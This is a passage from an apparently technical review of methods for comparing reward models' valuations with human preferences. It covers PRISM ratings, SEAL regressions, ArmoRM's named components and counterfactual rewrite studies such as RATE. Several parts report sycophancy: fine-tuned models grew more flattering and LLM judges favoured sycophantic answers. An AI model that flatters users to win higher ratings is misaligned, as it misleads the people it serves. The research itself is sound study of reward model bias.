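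weight = average weight + γ × stated priority

Priority is relative to each person's own average, since many people called almost everything important. If people reward what they say they value, γ should be positive. Across the seven text proxies, γ averaged 0.09 rating points per standard deviation of priority, with a standard error of 0.08, so the true value could easily be zero.

The researchers then measured the same attributes, such as creativity and safety, using participants' ratings of their favorite answer after each conversation. For each of the 21 models, they averaged these attribute ratings across half of the participants to form a profile, then used the profiles to predict how the other half rated the models. When one regression included both the profiles and the text proxies, the average γ was 0.85 for the profiles (standard error 0.23) and 0.00 for the proxies. People who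 put a high priority on creativity, for instance, tended to give higher ratings to models that other people found creative.

A general reputation for quality does not fully explain this. The profiles are very similar across attributes (average correlation 0.92), but γ was still 0.29 after the researchers removed what the attributes had in common. When they matched each priority with a different attribute's profile, the average γ was −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct matches.

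A serious limitation of the profiles is that a model's profile is the same for all its answers, like the benchmark scores in Caoui's analysis. So the result links people's priorities to kinds of models, but it does not show that people who value facts can recognize a factual answer. Perceptions can also be wrong. Longer answers tended to seem more factual, so a reward for perceived factuality could partly be a reward for length.

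### Poor self-knowledge, poor measures or changing contexts

People may not know what drives their ratings, but the evidence is mixed, because participants had some insight into length. Those who had asked for shorter answers in their written feedback on other conversations gave length less weight. The estimate implies that someone who asked for this every time would give length 6.16 points less weight than someone who never did, enough to cancel the average preference for longer answers. This is an extrapolation, because the software found such a request from only 7 percent of participants. The association also held when the researchers used only feedback from earlier conversations. The general priorities in the survey were much worse at predicting how much people rewarded length.

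Poor measurement explains more of the gap. Most of the text proxies had almost no relation to the perceptions they were meant to capture. For example, with the other features held constant, the count of caution phrases was almost uncorrelated with how safe an answer seemed. A third measure, which combined all twelve features to predict people's perceptions, gave a γ of 0.33, between the values for the proxies and the profiles, but only the difference between the proxies and the profiles is statistically clear. The profiles may do better partly because averaging over hundreds of raters removes noise, regardless of what the profiles measure.

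An additional standard deviation of length was worth 1.7 points more in conversations about controversial topics than in open-ended ones, and length also counted for more when the user's message was longer. The penalty for refusals and disclaimers was about 1.2 points smaller on controversial topics, where people may expect a chatbot to hold back its opinion.

Some ratings may not express a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for PRISM participants who had rated the same answer to the same message more than once. One person gave a reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. They examined 44 repeated ratings that differed by at least 15 points and attributed 25 to the rater having no real opinion. In another 14, they thought the rater had formed a view on the spot, depending on what the rater noticed.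 These shares cover only the inconsistent cases; among all pairs of identical or very similar exchanges rated by the same person, about 20 percent differed by 15 points or more.

Such noise may bias ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests are, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. If most of the requests were harmful, careless ratings near the middle of the scale could alone produce this gap. A reward model trained on everyone's ratings could then seem too permissive compared with the most careful raters, even if it had learned its training data perfectly.

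### When to call a reward model divergent

A reward model that placed a high value on length and none on caution phrases would match the PRISM ratings but not the participants' stated concern for safety. Whether such a model has departed from human values depends on why the participants' ratings differ from their stated concern.

If labelers do not know their own motives, the reward model has learned correctly from flawed labels. More data of the same kind would not help, so the developer would have to change the task, for example by having labelers check facts before they choose. If the proxies are inaccurate, the comparison reveals little about how much labelers or the reward model value safety. The analyst would need people to judge how safe each response is, then use those judgments in both regressions. If the weights change with context, the human and model valuations have to come from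 the same prompts, because a different mix of topics could create a gap between them or hide one.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model directly on the PRISM preferences, without a separate reward model, and invited 530 of the original participants back two years later. The returning participants preferred the fine-tuned versions to the original model. Judging by a language model's grades of the conversations, fine-tuning made the model more specific, but also more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend. Participants rewarded all three traits with higher ratings. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher.

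When participants were shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92 percent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Changing priorities are therefore less likely to explain the gap, although it is easy to agree with one's own words. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) cautions that these short statements probably capture whatever was on people's minds, including recent media coverage, rather than everything they value.

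There isn't a single revealed preference to use as the standard either. Kirk and colleagues collected ratings, rankings and hypothetical bids for a weekly subscription. Ratings and bids identified the same favorite model 72 percent of the time, but they matched behavior, such as which model a person wrote to first, only about 30 to 39 percent of the time. Kyrychenko and colleagues found that toxic language lowered an answer's score on average but raised its chance of getting the top score in a conversation. A reward model trained on winners could therefore value toxic language differently from one trained on scores. Since most developers keep only the winners, choices in the same format are the fairest test of whether a reward model learned the preferences in its data, while stated priorities are more useful for deciding whether it should have learned them.

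### What six conversations reveal about one person

PRISM raters also differ from one another. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* reports an average weight on length of 0.23, with ratings expressed in standard deviations, and a standard deviation of 0.17 between individual raters' weights. If the weights follow a bell curve, as the statistical model assumes, about 9 percent of people prefer the shorter answer when all else is equal. Raters also differed reliably in how they weighted refusals, coherence, factual density, and lists and headings.

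Identifying those 9 percent is much harder, because the median participant held only six conversations. Splitting each person's conversations in half at random and estimating the weights separately gave two sets of estimates with an average correlation of only 0.02. The differences may still be real, since simulated data with real differences of the estimated size gave a correlation of just 0.044 for length. By the standard formula for how reliability grows with more data, a fairly dependable estimate (a reliability of 0.7) would require roughly 150 conversations per person.

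Personal information did little to improve predictions. A regression with the same weights for everyone put 65.8 percent of pairs in the right order, and adding the best personal data raised that by 0.13 percentage points. A more flexible model without personal information raised it by 1.11 points. Kirk and colleagues found a similarly small benefit when they trained a model on each person's own preferences. People picked the personalized model's first answer in 31.8 percent of trials and that of a model trained on everyone's preferences in 28.5 percent. In hypothetical bids, people offered 43 cents a week more for the personalized model than for the original model, but only 10 cents more than for the one trained on everyone's preferences.

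People are also not fully consistent with themselves. When Kirk and colleagues compared each participant's ratings with their ranking from the same sitting, the two agreed on the favorite model only 68.8 percent of the time. A reward model that fails to predict some of a person's choices may therefore be no less consistent than the person. Because each labeler has only a handful of conversations, an analyst can compare a reward model with a whole population, or with large groups within it, but not with any one labeler.

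## Regressing a reward model's scores on response features

An analyst can find out what a reward model rewards by running a hedonic regression of its scores on response features. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) did this with the HH-RLHF dataset, comparing a reward model trained on the dataset's human choices with an earlier version that was not. Some developers make the regression unnecessary by building reward models whose scores are weighted sums of named parts.

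### How SEAL estimates valuations

Both of SEAL's reward models are small, with 435 million parameters, and came from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. OpenAssistant trained the earlier one on comparisons of summaries, answers to questions and responses to synthetic instructions, and the later one on the same data plus HH-RLHF.

GPT-4 Turbo labeled both responses in all 160,800 pairs for 19 features. Revel and colleagues call helpfulness and harmlessness "target features" because HH-RLHF was meant to teach them. The other 17 are "spoiler features", such as eloquence or a positive tone, which a reward model might learn by accident. The division is loose, since the spoilers also include refusals and breaches of privacy, which a developer would probably want the model to detect.

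The regression is

score = pair + Σ (β × feature) + error

The pair term absorbs whatever the two responses share, as the conversation term does in the PRISM regression. Each β measures how much the reward model values a feature, in points of score. Revel and colleagues call this the feature imprint. The table gives some of the imprints before and after training on HH-RLHF.

| Feature of the response | Before | After |
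|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| More positive by one step (negative, neutral, positive) | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Refuses the request | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Breaks someone's privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 |
| Honest | −0.26 | −0.17 |

If the scores are in log-odds, a harmless response would beat an otherwise equal harmful one 30 percent of the time before this training and 89 percent afterward. A change of scale alone could not turn a negative valuation of harmlessness into a positive one. Trade-off rates also changed, with eloquence worth about 1.8 times as much as helpfulness before the training and about three-quarters as much after.

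The imprints also imply a sensible policy on refusals. If GPT-4 labels a refusal as harmless but unhelpful, refusing an innocent request would lose 1.08 points for helpfulness and gain 0.61, leaving the refusal 0.47 points below a helpful answer. Refusing a dangerous request would also gain 2.09 points for harmlessness, putting the refusal 1.62 points above a response that complied. The earlier reward model would have favored compliance in both cases. This calculation, like the regression, assumes without testing that the valuations are additive.

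Other estimates are harder to believe. After training, coherent and honest responses appear to lose points, although labelers chose coherent responses more often than incoherent ones. Because the regression holds helpfulness and eloquence fixed, the coefficient on coherence describes unusual pairs, such as two equally helpful and eloquent responses of which only one makes sense. GPT-4 marked about 95 percent of responses as honest without checking facts, so the honesty estimate depends on the small share it didn't mark as honest, and those labels are doubtful. Even for the target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, both responses had the same labels in 73 percent of pairs.

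The labels for tone are the least reliable. When Revel and colleagues had two smaller language models, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, label 1 percent of the data, their labels largely agreed with GPT-4's on harmlessness and coherence. They agreed much less on sentiment and eloquence, and some of the labels were entirely uncorrelated. The regression also omits length, so if eloquent responses are usually longer, part of the 0.81 points for eloquence may be a reward for length.

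### Pairs where the reward model disagrees with people

SEAL defines alignment resistance as the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that the labeler rejected. This share fell from 43 percent before training on HH-RLHF to 26 percent after. In 18 percent of all pairs, the model scored the rejected response higher both before and after training, and in another 8 percent it did so only after training.

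Revel and colleagues compared the human choices in these pairs with GPT-4's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Where the labels favored one response, they matched the human choice in 86 percent of the pairs that both reward models got right, but only 34 percent of those both got wrong. Disagreement was also more common when the rejected response was eloquent or harmless, or the chosen one was sexually explicit. Labelers may have made mistakes in such pairs, or GPT-4 and the reward models may score helpfulness by similar standards that differ from people's.

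Under the Bradley–Terry formula, labelers sometimes choose the response with the lower true value. If they chose the better response 74 percent of the time, a perfect reward model would still score the rejected response higher in 26 percent of comparisons, so "resistance" is a misleading word for much of this disagreement.

### Rewording without changing the meaning

SEAL's third measure, alignment robustness, concerns the effect of changes in wording. The researchers instructed Mistral 7B to rewrite a random 1 percent of the pairs, altering only vocabulary and grammar and preserving the meaning, intent and intensity of every sentence. They then used GPT-4 to label the new versions and kept those whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had not changed.

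The reward model agreed with the human choice in 71 percent of the rewritten pairs, compared with 74 percent in the full dataset. Among the features tested, only changes in sentiment predicted a switch from agreement to disagreement. The reported odds of a switch were 1.13 times as high when the chosen response became less positive, and 1.12 times as high when the rejected one became more positive. Both results are consistent with the positive imprint for sentiment.

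These effects may be larger than they appear. The published standard errors are too small for a logistic regression on about 1,600 pairs, which suggests that the coefficients are really changes in probability, of about 12 and 10 percentage points. Either way, the test is weaker than a true experiment on tone, because Mistral was not instructed to make the text more positive. Tone changed as a side effect of rewriting, and other qualities may have changed with it.

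### Human choices in the same dataset

An analyst would need human estimates for the same features to tell whether these valuations differ from the labelers'. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) studied the human choices in HH-RLHF using four other features: length, refusal, toxicity and similarity in meaning to the prompt, a measure of relevance.

Chosen and rejected responses were almost alike in length, refusal rate, relevance and toxicity. The chosen ones averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. Refusal rates were 72 to 73 percent in both groups. Toxicity was close to zero for most responses, although the rejected group contained more extreme cases.

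Yet Oprea and Bâra found that adding these features to reward models helped considerably. Their best-performing model was the OpenAssistant model that SEAL had analyzed after it was trained on HH-RLHF.

| Information available to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 |
| Text and refusal | 0.76 |
| Text and length | 0.77 |
| Text and relevance | 0.79 |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 |
| Text and all four | 0.84 |

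Oprea and Bâra attribute the contrast to interactions, because a feature that makes little difference on average may matter in combination with other features or with the text. But a gain in accuracy does not show whether labelers like or dislike a feature, or how much of another feature would make up for it. The new models contain a weight for each feature, but this weight would not be the feature's full value, because the part of the model that processes the text can also respond to length or toxicity.

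The two studies therefore cannot show whether the reward model overvalues anything. SEAL estimates how many points of score are associated with each feature when the others are held fixed, while Oprea and Bâra report average differences between chosen and rejected responses. SEAL has no measure of length or relevance, and a toxicity score is not the same as a judgment that a response is harmless. Even features with the same name can differ between the studies. In SEAL, GPT-4 found refusals in 4.8 percent of responses, about one-fifteenth of the rate Oprea and Bâra report. Their measure may also have counted apologetic phrases or earlier turns of the conversation.

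Both studies found that refusals were equally common among chosen and rejected responses. Labelers may still have cared about refusals, because they could have preferred them in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF and rejected them in the helpfulness half, so that the two effects canceled out. A fair comparison would require fitting a logit to the human choices in each half separately, using SEAL's own labels, and comparing the resulting trade-off rates with the reward model's.

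### Nineteen named components

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts 19 separate ratings and combines them into one score. They froze an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters and fitted linear regressions from its internal representation of a response to ratings in eight datasets, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

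The components include correctness, truthfulness, verbosity and safety, but not warmth. Several overlap. For example, helpfulness appears twice because human annotators rated it in the HelpSteer dataset and GPT-4 rated it in the UltraFeedback dataset. The honesty component comes from UltraFeedback, so it predicts how honest GPT-4 would rate a response.

A small neural network, the gating network, takes the prompt as input and assigns each component a nonnegative weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Because the weights depend on the prompt, safety can count for more when a request is dangerous and less when it is a math problem. Wang and colleagues trained the gating network on human and AI preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss, leaving the components unchanged.

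Most of the components rise with verbosity, so any weighted average of them would favor long-winded answers. To prevent this, the developers subtract some of the verbosity rating from each component:

adjusted component = component − λ × verbosity

Each λ is chosen so that the adjusted component has zero rank correlation with verbosity in UltraFeedback. Because every component includes a deduction for verbosity, verbosity can have a negative weight in the final score. The correlation may not be zero for other kinds of prompts, and the deduction can remove credit for useful detail.

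Style still affects ArmoRM's accuracy. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) reports ArmoRM's results on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of correct and incorrect responses. ArmoRM scored 82.5 percent on the easy pairs, where style favors the correct response, but only 50.1 percent on the hard pairs, where style favors the incorrect one. Other reward models did worse on the hard pairs.

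### Reading the weights for one prompt

The final weights are available for any prompt without a regression. In an example from the model's documentation, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, a user asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and the three largest weights are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for following instructions. Raising the verbosity rating by 0.1 therefore lowers the score by about 0.011, and raising the code complexity rating by about 0.055 offsets this. These weights are not in log-odds, because the developers fitted a separate scaling factor when they trained the gating network.

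The arithmetic is exact, but the result makes little sense as a statement of values, because a list of synonyms contains no code. The code-complexity component was trained on ratings of programming answers, but it still returns a number for other text, and that number may track some general quality that helps predict preferences. The gating network is trained to predict preferences correctly, whether or not the components it relies on suit the prompt.

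### Do the components match their names?

ArmoRM's overall accuracy cannot show whether each of its components measures the quality it is named for. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it was built from, but a useful combination of components could produce that improvement even if some of them were misnamed.

An independent audit in 2026 tested each component separately by measuring how often it gave the higher rating to the response people preferred. Only one of the 19 components passed the audit's threshold of 65 percent accuracy on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, while 17 passed on RewardBench. The helpfulness component rated the preferred response higher in only 43 percent of the HH-RLHF pairs. But the sample included choices about harm, where the less helpful response may be the better one, so an accurate measure of helpfulness could also score below 50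 percent.

A better test used HelpSteer2, in which people rated responses on the same five scales as in HelpSteer. The audit selected pairs that differed by at least two points on one scale and by no more than one point on the others. The verbosity component ranked 95 percent of the verbosity pairs correctly, and the complexity component ranked 86 percent of the complexity pairs correctly, though there were only 35 of these. The helpfulness component ranked only 67 percent of the helpfulness pairs correctly, and the correctness component only 65 percent of the correctness pairs. Several other components predicted helpfulness slightly better than the helpfulness component did.

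The audit itself has a serious flaw, because it refers to components such as "engagement" and "depth" that are not among ArmoRM's 19 official names. Only its results for the five HelpSteer scales can be matched to components with reasonable confidence. Of these scales, verbosity and complexity seem accurately named, but helpfulness and correctness only loosely so. A weight on "correctness" is therefore poor evidence of how much ArmoRM values correct facts.

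Even when features are named after they are discovered, it can still be unclear what a reward model is rewarding. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model built from automatically discovered features, each with a visible weight. One feature with a positive weight is named "guidance and support". The texts that activate it include "Take care!" and an offer to help with something else, so the model may be rewarding friendly sign-offs as well as useful guidance.

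The name of a reward model's training data is also an unreliable guide to what the model rewards. According to *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), a reward model trained for harmlessness scored higher than one trained for helpfulness on tests of factuality and precise instruction following.

### Why a weight may not show what the model uses

Omitted-variable bias can make a regression assign value to a feature that doesn't affect the reward model's scores. If the model rewards only length, a regression on eloquence alone can still predict its scores well when eloquent responses are nearly always longer.

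A reward model can represent an attribute internally without using it in the score. For *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect six attributes, including correctness and verbosity, from reward models' internal representations. The classifiers were right 79.6 percent of the time with one reward model based on Llama 3.1 and 75.2 percent with an ordinary Llama 3.1 chat model, so most of this information is present without any reward training.

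ArmoRM's weights enter the score directly, but similar caution applies to any breakdown of a score into a sum. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, split the scores of ArmoRM and another reward model, Skywork, into exact contributions from their layers. Nadaf then replaced each layer's activity with its activity for a different response and measured how much the score changed. In one Skywork example, the final layer's main processing block contributed 5.6 points, but replacing its activity had almost no effect on the score. Replacing the activity of the first layer's block changed the score by 30 points. Across the tests, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

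Nadaf used only three response pairs per model for this comparison, and the parts were layers rather than attributes such as length or tone. Still, the result shows that a part's share of a score can poorly predict how the score changes when that part changes. The direct way to test an attribute's effect is to change that attribute in the response and score the response again.

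## Rewritten response pairs shown to reward models and people

A counterfactual pair is two versions of a response that differ mainly in one attribute. The difference between their scores estimates how much the reward model values that attribute. People can judge the same pairs, so this is the most direct way to compare their preferences with a reward model's. The main obstacle, as in the worked conjoint study, is that editing a response to change one attribute tends to change others too.

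### Rewriting a response twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for the unintended changes a language model makes when it edits a response. The researchers told GPT-4o to change one attribute, such as length or sentiment, and nothing else. GPT-4o usually changed the attribute, but it also fixed typos and tidied the formatting. Comparing the original with its rewrite therefore measures the value of the attribute and the cleanup together.

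Their solution is to have GPT-4o rewrite the response a second time, back to its original state, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. Both have been through GPT-4o, so both are free of typos. Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of response y that has the attribute, and Re(y, 0) one that lacks it. For a response that has the attribute from the start, the estimated effect is

effect = r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0))

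and for a response that lacks it,

effect = r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) estimate is the average over all responses. The two formulas can give different averages because removing helpfulness from a good answer may lower the reward more than adding it to a poor answer raises it.

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on an attribute that should not affect the score, whether a movie review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these, which began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite, which started with a consonant, scored −5.6, and so did a second rewrite, which started with a vowel again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes the vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. As they added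 more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, but RATE's estimate barely changed.

RATE is unbiased under two assumptions. First, the side effects of rewriting do not depend on its direction, so GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it adds the attribute as when it removes it. Second, the side effects add to the score separately from the attribute. Side effects then contribute the same expected amount to the scores of both rewrites, and subtracting one score from the other cancels it on average. The side effects can vary between responses, since random differences average out.

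The first assumption fails when GPT-4o consistently changes something else along with the attribute. If it adds examples whenever it lengthens an answer and cuts them whenever it shortens one, RATE will count the value of the examples as part of the value of length. The second rewrite may also fail to undo the first completely. In one published example, ArmoRM scored a short answer about solid-state drives at 0.134, its longer rewrite at 0.174, and the version that GPT-4o then shortened at 0.163. The estimated value of the extra length is 0.040 using the single rewrite and about 0.010 using RATE. But the shortened version still explained points that the original had only listed, so RATE may have removed some of the effect of length along with the side effects.

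One of the paper's main findings is that, for several leading reward models, RATE estimated a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known length bias of reward models may be mostly an artifact of such comparisons. Omitted variables probably do inflate the effect in the simple comparison, but incomplete shortening would make RATE's estimate too low.

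Some attributes cannot be reversed sensibly. A neutral question has no negative sentiment to restore, so GPT-4o turned one about folding clothes into a question about making them "annoyingly the same size". The researchers read samples to find such cases and dropped datasets where the attribute made no sense. For suitable attributes the method is cheap, and both rewrites of 25,000 movie reviews cost about $60.

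### Edits that reverse a preference

A related method starts with a pair of responses that a reward model has ranked. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o make the higher-scoring response worse, and the lower-scoring one better, on each of 15 attributes, then checked which edits reversed the ranking. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of pairs in which editing that attribute reverses the ranking.

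The method can show that two reward models make the same choice for different reasons. In one example, the first response declined to reveal private information about a phone number and the second tried to identify the number's owner. Two OpenAssistant reward models, apparently the same two that SEAL compared, both scored the first response higher. The earlier model's ranking flipped when GPT-4o rewrote that response to be less appropriate or less assertive. The later model's training data included choices about harm, and its ranking flipped only when the response became less sensitive or less informative.

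A flip rate does not measure how much an attribute is valued, however, because a small effect can reverse a pair whose scores are nearly equal, while a large one may not reverse a pair whose scores are far apart. Jiang and colleagues also rewrote each response only once, so their results include any side effects of the rewriting.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test of whether a score depends on the feature named in an explanation. Adding the feature to the lower-scoring response must raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response must lower that response's score. Attributes selected for contrastive explanations passed in 19 to 23 percent of cases, depending on the reward model. He and colleagues trained small language models to propose more specific explanations, such as "restates the user's details", and these passed in 38 to 48 percent.

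### Five attributes judged by both sides

None of these three studies asked people to judge the edited pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did, using 100 questions for each of five attributes: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The questions for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, where a vague answer is clearly a fault.

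GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to strengthen one attribute, and then rewrote the result to weaken that attribute. As in RATE, the paper compares the two rewrites. In its example of jargon, a plain sentence about healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". The sycophantic version validates the user's opinion and mirrors the user's language. The vague version mentions many aspects of a topic without discussing any of them in detail.

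Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored every pair. Their developers had trained all four on Skywork, a collection of 80,000 preference pairs, so the models may share errors. Three LLM judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also picked a winner. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. Crowdworkers in the United States and Britain judged four of the attributes, while the paper's authors judged vagueness because those questions required expertise. After the researchers dropped pairs without a majority, 85 to 98 remained for each attribute.

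They report two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the version with more of the attribute wins

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model and the human majority choose differently

Suppose that, out of ten pairs, people choose the version with more jargon only in pairs 1 and 2, and a reward model scores it higher only in pairs 3 and 4. Both have a skew of 20 percent, but they disagree on four pairs, so miscalibration is 40 percent. Miscalibration here means only disagreement, though elsewhere in machine learning it usually refers to misplaced confidence.

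### Agreement on lists, disagreement on jargon and vagueness

The table shows results averaged over all four reward models. The ranges and limits for length and vagueness are derived partly from the paper's averages across attributes.

| Attribute | Skew of people | Skew of reward models | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | about 90% | 89.5% | 12.6% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly lower | 40.6% |
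| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | 26–44% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | over 50% |
| Vagueness | under 25% | about 61% | over 50% |

People usually preferred the shorter version, while the reward models usually scored the longer one higher. In arenas, people tend to vote for longer answers, but those answers may be longer because they cover more, whereas GPT-4o had instructions to add only length. This difference supports the view that much of the apparent preference for length in arenas is a preference for completeness.

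A difference in scale cannot explain the results for length and vagueness. Random voting would pull people's skew toward 50 percent, but not past it. Random voting also cannot explain the gap on jargon, because people's skew was further from 50 percent than the reward models'.

Miscalibration is harder to interpret because it depends on how one-sided people's choices are. A rule that always picked the list would have disagreed with people about 10 percent of the time, so the reward models' 12.6 percent does not prove that they can tell when a list is appropriate. On jargon, a rule that always picked the plain version would have disagreed with people in 21 percent of pairs, less than half as often as the reward models did. Two unrelated sets of choices with the skews in the table would disagree in about 49 percent of pairs, so the reward models showed no ability to identify the few answers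 in which people accepted jargon.

The evidence for the finding on vagueness is weaker. The authors judged those pairs themselves, knowing what the study was about, and the questions came from their own field, so they would probably notice empty generalities that other users would miss. Their judgments are a good measure of whether an answer is informative, but not of what ordinary labelers reward.

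### Sycophancy and the choice of edit

LLM judges differed most from the reward models on sycophancy. They chose the sycophantic version in about 75 to 85 percent of pairs, compared with about 50 percent for people. A developer who replaces a reward model with an LLM judge could therefore increase the reward for flattery, even if the reward model had matched people on it. The judges' miscalibration was highest for length and vagueness.

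People's even split does not prove that they are indifferent to flattery, because the result depends on what the edit changes. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, GPT-4o could make an answer more agreeable by adopting the user's opinion, by adding warm words, or both. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*. They had language models rewrite replies that told Reddit users they had behaved badly in a personal conflict. The rewrites were meant to be more receptive, which means acknowledging the other person's view while still disagreeing with it. The verdict stayed the same in 98 percent of rewritten human comments, yet the rewrites scored higher on common measures of sycophancy.

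Two hundred people then compared originals with rewrites. On a seven-point scale, they rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.50 points higher than the originals, but the receptive versions of model-written replies only 0.13 points higher. Because the study used single rewrites, part of the 1.50-point gain may have come from the language model generally polishing hasty Reddit comments. Model-written replies have less room for polish, so 0.13 may be closer to the value of receptiveness alone. Those replies may also have been receptive enough already.

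A reward model that favors receptive disagreement would match the preferences of the people in this experiment, but an evaluation that treats all validation as sycophancy would count the model as biased. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that the value of agreement depended on context in the natural preference data they examined.

### What three votes can establish

A majority of raters may not choose the version that most people would prefer. If each rater has a 75 percent chance of choosing that version, a majority of three will choose it 84 percent of the time. A reward model that always matched the wider population would then have a miscalibration of 16 percent.

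Bharadwaj and colleagues report agreement rates of 72 to 86 percent, but their measure counts a two-to-one split as 67 percent agreement. Three people tossing coins would average 75 percent on this measure, and the raters agreed less than that on some attributes.

| Attribute | Agreement among raters |
|---|---|
| Length | 71.9% |
| Sycophancy | 74.1% |
| Jargon | 77.3% |
| Lists | 80.7% |
| Vagueness | 85.7% |

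For length and sycophancy, the raters agreed no more often than they would by chance. The majority vote is therefore very weak evidence of which version of a particular answer was better, and the miscalibration figures for these attributes are mostly noise. Skew is more reliable because it averages over all the pairs. With 89 pairs, people's skew of 33.7 percent for length has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 26-point gap from the reward models is unlikely to be due to chance.

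This much disagreement is not unusual. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a report on more than 100,000 comparisons of AI models, finds that attempts to predict which model a person will prefer reach no more than 66 percent accuracy, although its conversations are longer and more varied than the edited pairs.

Both measures also leave out the strength of a preference. A reward model that scores the jargon version 0.01 points higher counts the same as one that scores it 3 points higher, although training would amplify the larger bonus far more. Averaging the reward models' score differences, as RATE does, would preserve this information. For people, it would require fitting a logit to the individual votes.

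The results also don't give a trade-off rate between attributes. A skew shows how often a change helps, not how much, so dividing the skew for length by the skew for jargon would be meaningless. No pair was designed to set one attribute against another, such as a short answer full of jargon against a long one in plain language.

### How far the training data explain the gap

Bharadwaj and colleagues also compared how each attribute correlated with people's choices and with the reward models' choices. A correlation of +1 would mean that the version with more of the attribute always wins. The average correlation across the five attributes was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. For length, the correlations were −0.09 and +0.67. These correlations come from the same edited pairs as the skews, so they are not separate evidence for the gap.

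To find the cause, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data. The table shows how often the response with more of an attribute was preferred, among pairs where the two responses differed on that attribute.

| Attribute | Share of differing training pairs won |
|---|---|
| Lists | 65.5% |
| Jargon | 54.4% |
| Sycophancy | 47% |
| Length | 46% |
| Vagueness | 4% |

Jargon fits the explanation best. In the training data, the response with more jargon won slightly more than half the time, but in the edited pairs people rejected it four times out of five. Unedited answers with more jargon may also show more expertise, and labelers may have been rewarding that. If so, omitted-variable bias would lead a reward model trained on their choices to keep rewarding jargon in edited pairs, where it no longer comes with more expertise.

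The training data do not explain the other gaps. In these data, longer responses lost slightly more often than they won, yet the reward models favored them. Vague responses almost always lost, yet the reward models favored the vague version in about 61 percent of the edited pairs. Both imbalances run opposite to the models' preferences, so they do not fit the suggestion by Bharadwaj and colleagues that reward models amplify small imbalances in their data.

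The rewriting itself may explain part of the reward models' apparent preference for vagueness. In the paper's example, the vague answer is a bulleted overview under eight headings, and the specific one is ordinary prose. If GPT-4o tends to add bullets when it makes an answer vague and remove them when it makes the answer specific, rewriting twice cannot cancel this side effect, because it depends on the direction of the rewrite. The reward models scored lists higher in nearly 90 percent of the pairs that tested lists, so the bullets could account for some of the vague answers' higher scores.

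Smaller edits reduce this risk. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, studied a Chinese phrase meaning "not X, but Y", which chatbots use far more often than people do. They changed only the order, to "Y, not X". In answers where the correction was unnecessary, three of five reward models scored the original order higher in 68 to 77 percent of untied pairs. The preference persisted among pairs that a language model had rated equal on every relevant aspect of quality. A fourth model had a weaker preference for the original order, and the fifth favored the new one. Such a small edit leaves few other explanations for a change in score, but it tests a much narrower attribute than vagueness. Peng and colleagues did not collect human votes on the pairs, so the study doesn't show whether readers share the preference.

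### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Counterfactual pairs can also serve as training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither response had a given attribute and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They then trained the reward models further to score the chosen response above the altered one. Each attribute required only 500 to 1,000 such pairs. For lists and jargon, they mixed in ordinary arena examples to keep the training data realistic.

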